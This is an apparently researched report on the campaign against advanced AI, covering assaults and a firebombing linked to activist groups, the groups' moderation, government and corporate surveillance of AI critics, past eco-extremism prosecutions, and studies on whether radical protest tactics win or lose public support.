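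Her lawyer planned to argue *necessity*, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The same reasoning could seem to excuse much more serious crimes than chaining a door.

### How Stop AI dealt with its co-founder

In October 2025 Stop AI's members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall. Hall wanted a less frightening message, but Kirchner did not. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, recounts that Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Kirchner later apologised but, according to Hall, also told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me".

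Stop AI expelled Kirchner, kept him from accessing its money and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. Members were still in contact with him on the evening of 20 November and did not think he was an immediate threat. The next morning they found his home unlocked and empty. They warned security staff at the major AI companies and published a statement that named him, described the assault and asked him to let them know he was safe.

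Stop AI accepted serious damage to its reputation to protect people whose work it wants to ban. The weak point was that it took several days after the assault to warn the companies. But a public alarm on the first day might have isolated a distressed man who had apologised and was still talking to his friends. The group could have made the decision easier by agreeing in advance what would trigger a warning. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, nobody in the group had seen the man since he disappeared.

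Stop AI says that it also removed Reichstadter in 2025. Morgan reports that he left in August, before the assault, amid internal disputes. An expelled member can lose his authority in a group and still be active in the movement. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that Reichstadter went to jail in December for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. He also spoke at Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with the group.

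After Kirchner disappeared, the remaining organisers tried to change how members treated one another. Kaufmyn told Morgan that activists from Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement, were mentoring them. Extinction Rebellion practises what it calls "regenerative culture", in which campaigners look after each other as well as the cause. At a vigil at the end of 2025, Stop AI's members prayed for the safety of everyone, including AI company employees, whose lives they called "sacred".

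Stop AI's new approach was a sensible response to what had gone wrong. Kaufmyn had noticed that Kirchner was depressed and wanted to help, but found him guarded. A group that expects its members to talk about despair is more likely to hear about it early, though nobody has measured whether the approach works.

### What changed after April 2026

The groups' statements on the attack show little change in their rules. PauseAI promised to "continue to keep our community spaces moderated" and announced no new restriction. It probably had both codes, the safeguarding procedure and a volunteer agreement before it published its statement, because they appear in a list of its website's pages that has no entry for the statement. It may have reworded them since. PauseAI UK had also helped to run two days of training workshops for organisers in Brussels in February. Neither group's statement mentioned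 new training or a new policy on reporting people to the police.

PauseAI changed its emphasis. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attack, calls such violence "morally wrong" and says the group avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help the cause. This is a good reply to critics who thought advocates opposed violence only for tactical reasons. The piece also rejects the label "doomers" and calls a pause "entirely achievable", which gives frightened readers more hope than Yudkowsky offered in 2023.

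Stop AI made its larger changes in the winter before the attack. In April it only restated its commitment to nonviolence, "in both actions and statements". Neither group says it had reported Moreno-Gama to the police before the attack. Based on the published evidence, neither had seen him make a threat it could report.

### The limits of moderation

In December 2025 Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). His words were ambiguous, since another member could have used them to invite people to a march.

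Stricter screening would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a server has 10,000 members, one of whom will attack somebody. If moderators had a 90 per cent chance of flagging the attacker and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, they would flag about 101 people, each with a less than 1 per cent chance of being the attacker. Moderators could reasonably talk to all 101, but not report them all to the police.

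Strict rules can also move people to places moderators don't watch. Moreno-Gama stopped posting on Stop AI's forum once he learned that talk of violence would get him banned. The Decoder reports that between January and March 2026 he published six long essays on the blogging platform Substack, including one that praised a "Warrior" willing to kill for ideas. The essays were public, but no moderator was responsible for reading them. Neither group had banned him by then, so his case shows only that a clear rule can stop someone from posting on a forum without changing his mind.

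Research on larger bans has found a similar trade-off. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But in one of them, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, the remaining users became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation. A campaign group that bans someone protects its other members from him, but it may lose its best chance to talk him out of violence. PauseAI's safeguarding procedure would allow moderators to refer a worrying member to someone who could speak to him privately, but the group's account of Moreno-Gama mentions only the warning and no such referral.

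A PauseAI moderator had begun deleting Moreno-Gama's posts before the group realised that this could destroy evidence. Saving a copy of a user's messages before every ban would preserve the evidence and let the group check critics' claims about what the user had written. PauseAI has not said in its statement whether it changed the procedure.

### How other movements kept discipline

PauseAI's codes follow a long tradition. Volunteers in Martin Luther King's campaigns signed a pledge of nonviolence, and Soulforce (1998), an American gay rights group, adapted a version of it for its own protests. Metta Center's *A Pledge of Nonviolence* makes participants responsible for controlling anyone who departs from nonviolence, without using violence themselves. A blog post, *How to transform autocracy to democracy* (2025), calls a written code part of the key to a peaceful movement. These texts record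 what organisers believe. Comparing movements with and without such measures would provide stronger evidence.

Two marches in Memphis, Tennessee, in 1968 allow a rough comparison between having few marshals, the volunteers who keep a crowd in order, and having many. On 28 March, Martin Luther King Jr. led a march to support striking refuse workers, with few trained marshals present. Some young people broke shop windows, the police attacked the crowd, and an officer killed a 16-year-old. On 8 April, four days after King's murder, tens of thousands marched in near silence with many more marshals, and there was no violence. The marshals probably helped, but so did grief and the presence of the National Guard.

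Research on protests also links organisation to nonviolence. Ives and Lewis (2020), in *From Rallies to Riots*, found that protests were more likely to turn violent when no organisation ran them, and when the state had recently used repression. In *Violence, Nonviolence, and the Palestinian National Movement* (2011), Wendy Pearlman argued that a movement needs cohesion to stay nonviolent, because somebody has to coordinate large numbers of people and restrain those who want to fight. She found that Palestinian protest was more peaceful when the movement was united than when it had fragmented.

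The campaign against advanced AI is fragmented. PauseAI US excluded Kirchner, who helped found a more radical group, Stop AI, which later expelled him too. Each group had good reason to exclude him, but he ended up with nobody around him who had promised to be nonviolent. His time in Stop AI did help the people he might have harmed, because colleagues there knew him well enough to be worried and could warn them.

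These studies cover crowds and organised movements, so they offer little evidence about lone attackers. Neither Kirchner's alleged assault nor the firebombing took place at a demonstration, so marshals could not have prevented either.

### The argument over tone

Stop AI's protesters used to carry a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Hall still feels obliged to warn people, but thinks "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group wants to be honest about the stakes without making the message "all doom", so it now also talks about surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses. After Kirchner vanished, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly begged activists to stop saying AI may kill everyone by 2027.

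Other advocates think their side is already too timid. In a discussion Elmore (2025) began in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, one participant complained that AI policy professionals were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause, and warned that people who hide their opinions while seeking influence will find nobody listening once they have it. Elmore said she felt betrayed by former allies who had let the AI industry charm and intimidate them. *You can’t trust violence* condemns the attack on Altman's home but refuses to treat warnings about AI as extremism, saying that the unacceptable risk from AI "is simply a fact".

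Some of this disagreement is about emphasis. Hall and Kaufmyn have not said that extinction is unlikely, and Ellen objected to a specific date. Advocates who are unsure when superintelligence will arrive make their warnings more accurate by saying so. But advocates who expect extinction and tell a senator only about job losses mislead the senator about why they want a pause.

A broader message may not be calmer. Kaufmyn blames "corporations running the world" and wants people to stand up to billionaires. The shooting in Indianapolis suggests that people can turn violent over AI without fearing extinction, so a group that replaces fear with anger at the rich may not reduce the danger. Groups also have limited control over what their allies say. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, the AI researcher David Krueger urged people to take nonviolent action. But he also said that AI companies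 "have put a gun to all of our heads", words that PauseAI US would probably not have allowed on a sign.

Softening the message can drive frightened members away. Kirchner's quarrel with Stop AI began over the wording for a demonstration, and Hall thought the new tone had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". Leaders therefore have reason to talk to their most frightened members before changing slogans, though his reaction doesn't justify keeping the old ones.

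## How have governments and companies responded, and does it reach lawful protest?

Campaign groups can warn, expel or report a worrying member, but they have to leave arrests and guarding people's houses to police agencies and AI companies. Those agencies and companies also collect information about people who haven't threatened anyone, and some were doing so before the April 2026 firebombing.

### What the terrorism label would change

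The U.S. Attorney's Office said it would treat that attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Daniel Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The federal definition also covers dangerous crimes that appear intended to intimidate "a civilian population", so an attempt to frighten AI researchers out of their jobs might qualify.

At sentencing, however, much could depend on whether Moreno-Gama hoped to influence the government or only the companies. A federal guideline sharply lengthens the recommended sentence for certain crimes, including arson, if the offender was trying to influence a government or retaliate against it. It raises the crime's seriousness by 12 levels and treats a first offender as if he had the most serious category of criminal record. For a first offender who tries to burn down a house, the recommendation would rise from about five years,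 the legal minimum, to between 27 and 34 years, before any adjustment for intent to kill. The two federal charges against Moreno-Gama together carry at most 30 years.

### The "anti-tech extremism" documents

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents about "anti-tech extremism" from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police pool intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* describes how broad the category is. New York police analysts wrote about the trial of the Zizians' alleged leader, while several fusion centres monitored town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres. The New York analysts also predicted that AI might cause "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest" within five years.

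The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. That standard is sound, but it gives no reason for a fusion centre to monitor a budget meeting.

A bulletin circulated by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, shows how analysts blurred the line between violent threats and lawful protest. In the bulletin, which appears to date from 4 December 2025, they judged that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could …* (2026), the analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat and admitted they had no specific information about plans to attack any local site.

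The analysts relied on news articles and online posts. Some posts talked about burning data centres down or blowing them up, but others were much weaker evidence. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026), the Intercept article that published the bulletin, describes an anarchist blog post calling for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, illustrated with a cartoon computer full of arrows. The analysts also included a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centres, which The Intercept found elsewhere with no connection to any particular site.

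The bulletin then listed signs that the threat was growing: "more disruptive First Amendment activity", small acts of vandalism, online calls for boycotts or protests, and extensive criticism of higher electricity bills. All of these except vandalism can be lawful.

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common among future attackers than among everyone else. The Intercept cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. Even if every future attacker shared that view, knowing that someone held it would make them only about 1.4 times as likely to be an attacker (1 ÷ 0.7). A post about carrying explosives to a named site would be a much stronger warning sign.

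Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, said such reports provide "situational awareness" and do not treat protected speech as criminal. The analysts were right to expect violence, since someone shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home over a data centre four months later. But their list could still lead an officer to see a complaint about electricity prices as a step towards arson.

Investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw (2026) is more critical, writing that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security use the new category against protected speech whether or not anyone intends a crime. He also cites leaked State Department documents in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told employees that the department was monitoring an alliance of "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements". The Philadelphia bulletin supports his claim that police collect information about lawful critics,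 but it does not show that they have arrested anyone for criticising AI. Stop AI's members, who did break the law, faced trespassing and related charges in a local court.

### From terrorism to foreign influence

The Trump administration already had a policy of looking for organisations behind political violence. In September 2025 the president signed a memorandum, NSPM-7, which called for a strategy to investigate everyone involved in "criminal and terroristic conspiracies", including the people who fund them. In a July 2026 essay on Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* page, Melinda Haas called the memorandum the "legal engine" of a wave of terrorism prosecutions against left-wing protesters. The president can use a memorandum to direct investigations, but it cannot create a crime, so prosecutors still need a law that Congress has passed.

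According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the memorandum also revived interest in the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law. The memorandum directed federal task forces to investigate organisations and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, citizens or foundations. Pause campaigners can hardly avoid foreign ties, since they want a treaty and organise in several countries. Such ties are legal in themselves but could prompt an investigation.

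In June 2026 senior House Republicans asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns to block American data centres. Collins (2026) pointed out in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* that Republicans lead 55 per cent of the opposition. Days later, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of left-wing nonprofits that he said the Chinese government ultimately funded. He complained in his letter that nobody in the network had been charged under the 1938 Foreign Agents Registration Act.

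President Trump widened the accusation in September to include people who warn of extinction. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, quotes a post in which Trump called people who say "AI is going to destroy the World" revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause". He said the same of people who think data centres are bad for their neighbourhoods. The same week, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, may have to register with the government or face prosecution.

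Klippenstein sees the warning as aimed at AI protesters, though he acknowledges it names no particular protest. The timing makes his reading plausible, but the law is narrower than his account of the warning suggests. A person becomes a foreign agent by acting at a foreign principal's request or under its direction or control. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill does not become a foreign agent just because her opposition pleases Beijing. If prosecutors ignored this requirement, they could threaten almost any critic of American policy.

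### Bodyguards and private intelligence

According to its stock-market filing, Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei in 2025, more than four times his salary (Lin 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*). Meta spends far more on guarding Mark Zuckerberg. SpaceX paid Elon Musk's own security firm $4 million in a year, twice as much as two years earlier, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which draws on a Guardian investigation. Anthropic's figure covers 2025, so it cannot reflect the attacks of 2026. Musk and Zuckerberg would need guards even if nobody feared AI, because they are famous, extremely rich and politically prominent.

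Guards protect a person without restricting anyone's speech. Intelligence work is harder to limit, and AI companies are now hiring national security and counter-terrorism experts.

Private firms also sell intelligence about the industry's critics. According to Boguslaw, the corporate intelligence company RANE Network offered a federal energy regulator a report in March 2025 on rising "anti-technology sector sentiment". In a webinar in May 2026, RANE's analysts discussed protests by artists, unions and laid-off workers, and warned that some environmental and anti-technology groups had turned to violent extremism. Kroll, the largest company in the business, offers data-centre operators "risk intelligence" that covers activism and labour tensions.

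The widely quoted sevenfold rise in threats comes from Liferaft, a firm owned by the security company Securitas. Its July report analysed thousands of posts on subjects such as "opposition to new data centers" and "grievance over the resources these facilities consume". Many people who hold such views would never threaten anyone. If Liferaft counted their posts as threats, part of the sevenfold rise would be lawful complaint.

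### Is Anthropic monitoring activists?

*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), a Cybernews report from September 2026, brought the most serious accusation of corporate spying to its widest audience. The evidence comes from Boguslaw's investigation for The American Prospect, which relied mainly on a job advertisement and a podcast.

Anthropic had advertised in August for an intelligence specialist to identify, track and investigate "global threats including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and spying by foreign states. The job would include research on "specific threats, actors, and events". In the podcast, recorded the year before, two Anthropic security managers described learning from Samdesk, a service that detects unfolding events, that a protest would start earlier than planned. They had an hour to reroute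 a visiting executive and bring the executive into a hotel through a service entrance. One manager also said the aim was to move from reacting to incidents to "predictive and preventative" work.

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment, but in July it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

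This evidence shows that Anthropic watches for protests near its executives, keeps track of certain individuals and counts activism among the threats it wants investigated, but it doesn't show that the company keeps files on peaceful campaigners. The job advertisement is troubling mainly because it lists activism beside terrorism without specifying what kind of activism. Anthropic could settle much of the matter by publishing how it decides whom to add to its list of persons of interest, how long people stay on it and who else sees their names.

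The podcast example is less alarming. A company can find out when a march starts and avoid it without recording who took part.

The San Francisco Standard reported a harder case, which Boguslaw also discusses. A man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic told the police but refused to show them the messages, citing its policy. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking. A statement that names a target and mentions a weapon justifies a call to the police, who are better placed than a software company to find out whether someone is joking. But by withholding the messages, Anthropic left the police with no way to judge the accusation.

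Companies have a reason to report too many people, because they will take the blame if they ignore someone who later attacks. A legal expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* said that AI companies feel more pressure to over-report as the public comes to hate them, even though they know some of the people they name "shouldn't be targeted".

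Information might soon flow more easily in both directions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that dams and hospitals already have. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) cites unnamed sources who say this would serve largely to increase surveillance of critics. ARI (2026) gives different reasons, including corrupted training data and flaws in one model that spread to everything built on it. Those problems are real and unrelated to protesters, but a system for sharing warnings about hackers could also carry warnings about demonstrations unless its rules forbid that.

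### The arguments for and against monitoring

People who favour monitoring can point to actual attacks. Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that listed targets, and someone looking for threats against AI companies might have found his public essays beforehand. According to The National, the Justice Department says opposition to data centres was one motive behind a foiled plan to attack an event at the White House in June 2026. A lone attacker may belong to no group and have no funders, so his public writing may be the only warning police get.

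This is a good argument for reading public threats but a much weaker one for following town halls, because neither his document nor his essays came from a town hall. The Counter Extremism Project suggests that analysts look for a specific target, reconnaissance, the means to attack and movement towards action, not for opposition to AI alone. By that standard, the report about the man with the rifle was justified, and the Philadelphia analysts should have left out the electricity bills.

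Monitoring can also deter people from speaking, though this effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the people who stayed away from a council meeting. Those who are deterred have little chance of stopping the monitoring in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that political activists could not sue over the US Army's surveillance of civilians merely because it made them afraid to speak. They had to show a more direct injury. Companies have even more freedom to monitor people, because the First Amendment restrains only the government.

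Some researchers of extremism worry that surveillance could cause the violence it is meant to prevent. The Counter Extremism Project, drawing on the April 2026 article by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, warns that treating lawful opposition as a security threat may convince people that peaceful protest is useless. Mauro Lubrano told an audience in Washington that people harmed by progress "have all the rights to be involved in shaping it", The National reports, and he and Veilleux-Lepage both cautioned against equating organised opposition or calls for regulation with extremism. According to AlterNet, Lubrano said he hoped governments would avoid the mistakes they made with other kinds of extremism, but added, "Something tells me that we're not off to a great start."

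Veilleux-Lepage also rejects the idea that regulating AI rewards violence. He defended a temporary halt to data-centre construction in New York state because studying the effects on water and the environment first would answer people's complaints. Politicians should be able to adopt a good policy even if a violent person also wanted it, because otherwise one attacker could prevent a reform by supporting it.

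A further, practical objection is that campaigners may hesitate to warn the police about someone if they think the police regard their whole movement as a threat. Stop AI's warning about its co-founder drew on what his colleagues had seen and heard in private, which no search of public posts would have revealed.

### The precedent of the 2000s

American police have faced a similar problem before. In the 1990s and 2000s, the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, loose networks of secret cells, burned ski lodges, laboratories, timber offices and car dealerships. They killed nobody, but an FBI official told the Senate in 2005 that environmental and animal-rights extremists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat. Prosecutions in four cases from the period ended very differently.

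| Case | Alleged conduct | Charges | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Backfire, Oregon | A series of arsons from 1996 to 2001 | Arson and conspiracy | Ten people received terms of about three to 13 years in 2007; the judge applied the terrorism increase to some of them |
| Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, New Jersey | A campaign against an animal-testing company that published home addresses and praised vandalism | Conspiracy under a 1992 law protecting animal businesses; stalking | A jury convicted six people in 2006; they received one to six years |
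| Eric McDavid, California | A plot to bomb or burn targets including a dam | Conspiracy | He received almost 20 years, then went free in 2015 after the government admitted withholding evidence |
| Protests at researchers' homes, California | Chanting, chalking slogans and distributing leaflets | The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 | A judge dismissed the case in 2010 because the indictment did not say what each person had done |

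Operation Backfire is the best precedent for people who want firm policing. Investigators concentrated on particular fires and persuaded one of the arsonists to record his former associates, and prosecutors convicted people of serious crimes. They did not need to treat environmentalism as a warning sign. The judge decided separately for each defendant whether to apply the terrorism increase to the sentence, based on whether that person's crimes were aimed at the government.

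The Huntingdon case is closer to the boundary between protected speech and crime, and is relevant to anyone who might publish AI researchers' addresses. The campaigners' website celebrated attacks on people connected with the company, and some of those people had their homes vandalised. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the campaigners' convictions by two votes to one. It held that the First Amendment protected much of what the website published, but did not protect helping to coordinate illegal attacks on computers or intimidating people who had reason to fear they would be targeted next.

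Congress had meanwhile passed the 2006 law, which covered more businesses and more kinds of intimidation. Its first major test was the failed case over home protests. Five activists later challenged the law, saying that fear of prosecution had made them give up lawful protest. A federal appeals court dismissed their suit in 2014 because they had not shown they were likely to face charges, so the judges never ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

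Investigators went well beyond the arsonists. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of groups that included Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. He found no evidence that agents had chosen the groups purely for their views, but some investigations had a weak factual basis or went on too long. The FBI had also classified some nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism and put people on a watchlist because of it. Pennsylvania's governor apologised that same year, according to The Intercept, because the state had paid a private firm for alarming reports on groups such as opponents of gas drilling. The firms now selling reports on opponents of data centres offer a similar service.

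This history gives less support to the claim that heavy policing leads to violence. Someone firebombed a California researcher's home in 2008, two years after Congress passed its new law, but large arsons by these networks later became rare in the United States. Prison, informers and fear of long sentences probably helped, though the movements might also have declined by themselves. The arsonists had already chosen violence, so their behavior is weak evidence of how peaceful campaigners react when they discover that police are watching them. Police were able to break up violent cells by investigating crimes, while their investigations of lawful groups helped little and caused a scandal.

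## Do radical tactics and violence win or lose support?

Politicians are unlikely to restrain some of the world's richest companies unless voters want them to, so campaigners for a pause have to care how their side's conduct affects public opinion. People debating this often fail to distinguish between alarming messages, disruptive but peaceful protest, and violence. Researchers have tested the effects of all three, though mostly in movements unrelated to AI.

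### Do warnings of extinction persuade people?

Some critics of existential-risk warnings argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

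The experiment randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so the tone was much the same across subjects. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference between the groups' later answers should come from the headlines.

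Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reliably make them care less about present harms. The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and once they adjusted for the chance that some would look true by luck, this result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

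This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop individuals from worrying about deepfakes. Institutions might still be distracted. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

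Worrying people is also different from getting them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

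Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk came last among the 18 messages because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their survey did not test these explanations. It also only compared the messages with one another, so jobs could have come first and existential risk last whether all of the messages would move people to act or none would. The researchers would need a control group to show that any message does. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI.

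Extinction came last, but probably not because people find the idea absurd. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in various polls about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, roughly as many as the 57 per cent in their own five-country survey who worried about its effect on jobs. But many people seem not to give this concern much thought. They tend to think a catastrophe unlikely, and they rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment when asked about important problems.

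The results suggest that the dispute over tone inside Stop AI has lower stakes than its members feared. A group could talk more about jobs and children without losing the public, and might gain support. A message about jobs has a drawback, though, because people in focus groups who worried about losing work often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem with politics. Neither team measured anger or approval of violence, so their work does not show that a message about jobs is safer than one about extinction. Similarly, a frightening video's huge audience does not show that viewers came to support a policy.

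### The activist's dilemma

Stop AI blockaded OpenAI's doors to attract attention that a lawful march would not. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied the drawbacks of such tactics in *The activist's dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, they compared people's reactions to moderate protests and extreme ones, which people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The extreme protests included blocking highways and vandalising property.

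In six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, whether it stood for animal rights, opposed Donald Trump or opposed abortion. They tended to see the extreme actions as immoral, so they felt less emotionally connected to the protesters and were less likely to identify with the movement. In five of the experiments, this reaction also reduced support for the cause itself. Yet extreme protest can pressure the institutions able to grant a movement's demands, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research. Activists therefore have to choose between keeping the public on their side and getting the attention of people in power.

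James Ozden, who has worked on surveys of disruptive climate protest, thinks experiments make such protest look worse than it is. He points out that everyone in an experiment such as *Feinberg et al., 2020* sees the protest they are assigned, whereas in real life a peaceful march may get no coverage and a blockade may lead the news. Suppose a march raises support by 2 percentage points among the 1 per cent of the public who hear of it, while a blockade raises support by only half a point but reaches 40 per cent. The march then adds 0.02 points across the whole public and the blockade adds 0.2, ten times as much. The argument holds only if the blockade wins over more people than it repels. If it instead lowers support by half a point among those who hear of it, support across the whole public falls by 0.2 points, ten times what the march gained.

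Researchers disagree about whether radical tactics reduce support for the cause as well as for the protesters. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists also spray-painted property. The blockade lowered their opinion of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement or for action on climate change. Studies this small can easily miss a modest effect. With about 255 people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary).

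Activists want new members as well as public support. A protest that annoys most people might still attract a few committed recruits, and a small group such as Stop AI would notice 100 new members much more than a slight fall in its popularity.

### How radicals can help moderates

Extreme tactics can also raise or lower support for a movement's moderates, a change called the *radical flank effect*. The moderates lose support if people lump all the groups together, but they may look more reasonable than before if people compare them with the radicals.

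Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one with 2,772 people in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants first read about a group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately, then about a moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. Any consistent difference in how people rated the moderate group must therefore have come from what they had read about the first.

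In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil-fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderates lobbied, petitioned and held peaceful demonstrations. Support for the moderates averaged 73.2 points among people who had read about radical tactics and 69.3 among people who had read about moderate ones. Willingness to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions averaged 53.1 in the first group and 48.9 in the second. The gain in support was small in both experiments, about 0.14 of a standard deviation.

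In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points but raised support for the moderates by only 0.24. A movement would therefore benefit overall only if the moderates' popularity mattered much more than the radicals', which may be true if the moderates are the ones who negotiate with politicians.

Radical aims had no comparable effect. People who read about a group demanding an end to all fossil fuels within a year were no more supportive of the moderates than people who read about a 15-year phase-out. If the same holds for AI, MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt will not by itself make Amodei's slower pace look like a sensible compromise, although many people in politics assume extreme demands have that effect. Stop AI's blockades would be more likely to make PauseAI's lawful marches look reasonable.

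A British study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests for Social Change Lab, a research group. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent.

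That rise alone proves little, because a United Nations climate conference took place in the same fortnight. The researchers therefore looked for a link between the two changes, and found that support for Friends of the Earth rose more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown more. Each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support on the survey's rating scales. But average awareness grew by only 0.21 points, so this link accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support. Most of the rise must have had another source, and the conference is an obvious candidate.

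Interviewing the same people twice rules out the possibility that the second survey reached people more sympathetic to environmental causes. But awareness of the protests still wasn't random, because someone who followed the news closely that week would have heard about both the protests and the conference. Social Change Lab replies that general climate news should also have raised support for climate policies, yet awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth and not with support for those policies.

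People who became more aware of the protests liked the moderates better, but their support for climate policy did not rise and if anything fell slightly. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, which combined surveys with an analysis of press coverage, likewise found that the group won considerable media attention but had more limited success beyond that. Popularity for PauseAI would be of little use to its members if it did not make a pause more likely.

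The positive effect depends on the public telling moderates and radicals apart. Simpson and colleagues warn that it could shrink or reverse if opponents convince people that the groups are the same. Their participants read clear descriptions of two separate groups within minutes of each other, which makes comparison easier. Social Change Lab suggests the effect works best in large movements with well-known factions. The campaign against advanced AI is small, and PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI have similar names and overlapping histories. After the firebombing, critics with large audiences described the suspect as a PauseAI member, an association that could turn the effect negative.

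### Riots in Barcelona

Experiments on invented groups can't show how people react to serious violence by a movement they know. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza were able to measure this in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'* (2019) because riots broke out during their survey. The 15-M movement, or *indignados*, had begun in May 2011 with protests against austerity and the occupation of Spanish city squares. It was popular and almost entirely peaceful. On 23 May 2016 police evicted squatters from a former bank in Barcelona where a local chapter of the movement used to meet. The protests that followed turned into several nights of rioting, with burning barricades and dozens of injuries.

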